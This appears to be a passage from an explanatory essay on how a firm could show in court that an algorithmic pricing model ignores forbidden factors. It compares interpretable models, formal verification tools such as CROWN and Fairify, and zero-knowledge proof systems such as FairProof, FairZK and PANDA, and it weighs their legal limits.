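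Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Recent evidence mostly supports her view for data in tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when there isn't much of it, but notes that they lose accuracy when the result depends on complicated combinations of inputs. Delivery costs may depend on a few such combinations. For example, a bulky order might need a bigger van only on a long route. A model can account for this with a term that combines distance and order size.

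*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) did best at predicting quantities. Methods that deliberately kept their models very simple took much longer to train, but this would matter little to a firm that trains once a month. *XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable neural network against opaque models. The network matched all the basic opaque models, including the popular XGBoost, on two datasets and came slightly below XGBoost on a third.

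A model can also be called transparent and still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that additive models with paired terms often learn surfaces too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. A court might accept a steady rise in cost with distance, but it would want to know why a 7 km delivery of 14 items costs $1.80 more than one of 13 items. Koike restricts every paired term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with irregular pairs. Accuracy also depended on how many terms a person would have to inspect, so a firm has some choice about how many it asks a judge to review.

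### Checking every customer in a range

Some firms will want to keep a neural network, or will need to give it an input that contains traces of a forbidden one. Formal verification can sometimes prove how such a model behaves for every input in a range, without trying the inputs one by one. Suppose a tiny network charges

price = 2 × km + max(0, km + s − 4),

where *s* is past spending on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is a typical building block of neural networks and stays at zero until the sum inside it becomes positive. For anyone within 3 km, km + s is at most 4, so the term is zero whatever the customer has spent. That one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many combinations of distance and spending. Beyond 3 km the property fails. At 4 km, the lightest spender pays $8 and the heaviest pays $9, which is a counterexample the firm can look at.

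A real network has many such terms, and each can be on or off. Twenty terms give up to a million combinations, and 40 give up to a trillion. *Fairify* reduces the work by splitting the input range into parts and removing the units that can't affect the result within each part, then passes each part to a logical solver. Its evaluation covered 25 networks from four real-world sources. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) used a different kind of solver for the same goal, a guarantee over all possible individuals, and also built the check into training. The training step matters because verifying a model doesn't make it fairer, as *Correct-By-Construction* points out, and a firm that receives a counterexample still has to fix the model.

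A firm can check much larger networks if it checks one customer at a time. A method called CROWN replaces each curved or bent step in the network with a straight line above it and another below it, then carries these limits through to the output. In tests reported in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), CROWN 
took less than half a second per input on a network with 2.9 million parameters to certify that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit would not change the answer.

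CROWN gains this speed by using limits that may be too loose, so it can fail to certify a true claim. It also can't reliably show that a claim is false. Zhong and colleagues note that settling every such question exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. A firm with the burden of proof could therefore have a model that uses only permitted factors and still be unable to prove it in court.

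A firm does not need to verify non-interference for a pricing model that never receives past spending. Verification would be more valuable for a claim about cost. The firm could write down a cost formula and use a tool to prove that no customer's price ever differs from it by more than 10 cents. Unlike a sample, the proof would also cover future customers. The firm would probably need a small model for this, and it would still have to defend the formula with records.

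### Proofs about a secret model

Verification tools need the model's parameters, which firms often regard as trade secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a firm can prove a statement about its model without revealing the parameters. The firm first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the parameters. The code reveals nothing about them, but the firm can't later produce different parameters that match it. The firm then generates a proof that the committed model has some property, or that it produced a particular price. Roughly speaking, the software turns the calculation into equations between polynomials, and the verifier checks them at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail, because two different polynomials agree at very few points.

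Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system that gives each customer a personal certificate. Take a lender whose model must ignore whether an applicant is a foreign worker. The system works out the certificate in three steps:

1. Fix the forbidden factor at one of its possible values.
2. Calculate how far the applicant's other characteristics could move before the decision changed.
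3. Repeat for the other values and report the smallest distance.

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, the certificate is 0.3. Within that distance of the applicant's real characteristics, the forbidden factor does not affect the decision. To save computing time, the system reports a figure that may be lower than the true one but never higher. The system also proves that the committed model made the decision, which stops a lender from showing the court a fair model while using another one on its customers.

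On a standard set of German loan applications, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. Generating certificates for 10,000 decisions a day would keep eight or nine processor cores busy around the clock. The models were tiny, with two hidden layers of between two and eight units each, and Yadav and colleagues expected the method to become impractical for very large models. The method applies to decisions such as yes or no, so the delivery firm would need a different kind of certificate for its prices, which can change with every metre of distance.

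Later systems handle far larger models, but they don't all prove the same thing:

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | The forbidden factor makes no difference to decisions near one person | About 130 parameters | About 1.17 minutes on the German loan data |
| zkLLM | A language model produced a given output | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes |
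| FairZK (2025) | The gap between two groups' average results is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA (2026) | Small changes to one input don't change the answer | 2.9 million parameters | About 4 to 6 minutes |

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate a limit on the gap between groups from the model's parameters and some general statistics, such as each group's average income. Because their system doesn't check individual decisions, it could handle a model with 47 million parameters. They estimate that an earlier system, which proved a sample of decisions one by one, would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. But as with the name swaps, a small average gap doesn't show that a model ignores the forbidden factor. A larger gap doesn't show that it uses one either, since the delivery firm's averaged-out prices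 still differ between groups for a legitimate reason.

PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, comes closer to what an individual customer would want. It runs CROWN in the ordinary way and then proves only that the resulting limits are correct. For a smooth S-shaped step, for example, it can confirm that a straight line stays above the curve over a whole interval by checking only the two ends and the two points where the curve is parallel to the line. Checking a proof for the largest networks takes 10 to 14 seconds. On a small network from FairProof's tests, PANDA took 35 seconds to generate a proof, about half FairProof's time.

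Secrecy still requires a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues report that producing a proof for their larger networks takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as running CROWN alone. Their test version also left out the final steps that make the proofs fully secret, which they expect to add only a little time. PANDA proves its claim for a copy of the network with rounded numbers. In the tests, this copy passed wherever the original did, but there is no proof that rounding never affects the result. A rival system, Azkaban, has such a guarantee, but its proofs are slower and larger.

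A firm that prices with a large language model has far fewer options. It could prove that the committed model produced the $11 price. Each such proof would take 15 minutes by zkLLM's figures, and it wouldn't show the reasons for the price.

Publishing a commitment takes little work by comparison, so a firm that retrains its model every month could commit to each version before using it and generate proofs only for the prices that customers dispute. It would have to keep each version's parameters, because nobody can recover them from the commitment.

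### What stays open to dispute

The $3-per-kilometre model would pass every test of non-interference described so far. A verification tool would certify it for all customers, and a zero-knowledge proof could convince the public of this without revealing the rate. Both results would be mathematically correct, but a light spender 3 km away would still pay $9 because of what other people in the district had spent.

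An opposing expert would therefore question the choices behind the mathematics rather than the mathematics itself, including the choice of which property to prove. A firm that can prove a small gap between groups, but not that each price follows cost, will naturally offer the first proof and may call it a proof of fairness. The statute has to specify which property matters, and New Jersey's "reasonable costs" isn't yet a formula that software can check.

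A proof that the model doesn't use the past-spending field doesn't rule out the use of past spending if another field holds the loyalty tier. The proof also takes the inputs as given, so it doesn't establish that the customer lives 10 km away or that parking took 6 minutes.

Training data raise the hardest questions. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have extended zero-knowledge methods to training, so a firm could prove that it trained its model correctly on a committed set of old prices. But that proof would not reveal the problem in the delivery example, where correct training produced the $3 rate. To discover the extra dollar, the expert would have to compare the old prices with the spending records.

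Keeping the model secret may help the firm more than the court. An expert who receives the model under seal, as the FTC received some cost studies, can test any property that seems relevant, while someone who receives a zero-knowledge proof can check only the statement the firm chose to prove. The proofs are more useful to people who will never get access to the model, such as shoppers, competitors and a small grocer deciding whether to rent a pricing model.

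### Proof by construction and the five demands

The methods do well on the demands that the Chicago dairies failed to meet, but they do badly on the demand for a record of costs, which the dairies took for granted.

| Method | Measured | True of the individual | Covers the whole difference | Caused by the permitted factor | Open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factor out | No | Yes | No | Rules out direct use only | Yes, with access to the data fields |
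| Averaging it out | Estimated from past data | Yes, if similar customers exist | No | Removes proxies if the data still reveal them | Only with the forbidden data |
| Readable model | Only with cost records | Yes | Yes | Shows each charge but not its origin | Yes |
| Formal verification | Only with cost records | Yes, throughout the range | If the property concerns cost | Usually rules out direct use only | Yes, with the model |
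| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with cost records | Depends on the property | Depends on the property | Depends on the property | Yes, but only the chosen statement |

The entries for cause need the most care. Of these methods, only averaging is designed to remove a proxy's effect, and it works on the $2 postcode surcharge only if some light spenders live in the surcharged postcodes and the old prices predate the proxy. If the surcharge came from parking times, a model that also sees past spending should still charge light and heavy spenders in those postcodes the same extra $2, and averaging would leave the surcharge in place. If it came from past spending, most of it should move to the spending term, where averaging would remove it. Averaging is therefore an advance for a firm that still has its early records, because no attribution method or name swap could separate the two cases.

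A readable model fitted to measured costs would put the firm in much the same position as American Motors, with a schedule of charges and the time records to support it. The firm's software could apply the schedule to every order, so the firm would not need the broad customer classes that Borden and Standard Motor Products had to defend. The remaining arguments would be familiar ones, such as how much of a van's idle time should be charged to a distant customer.
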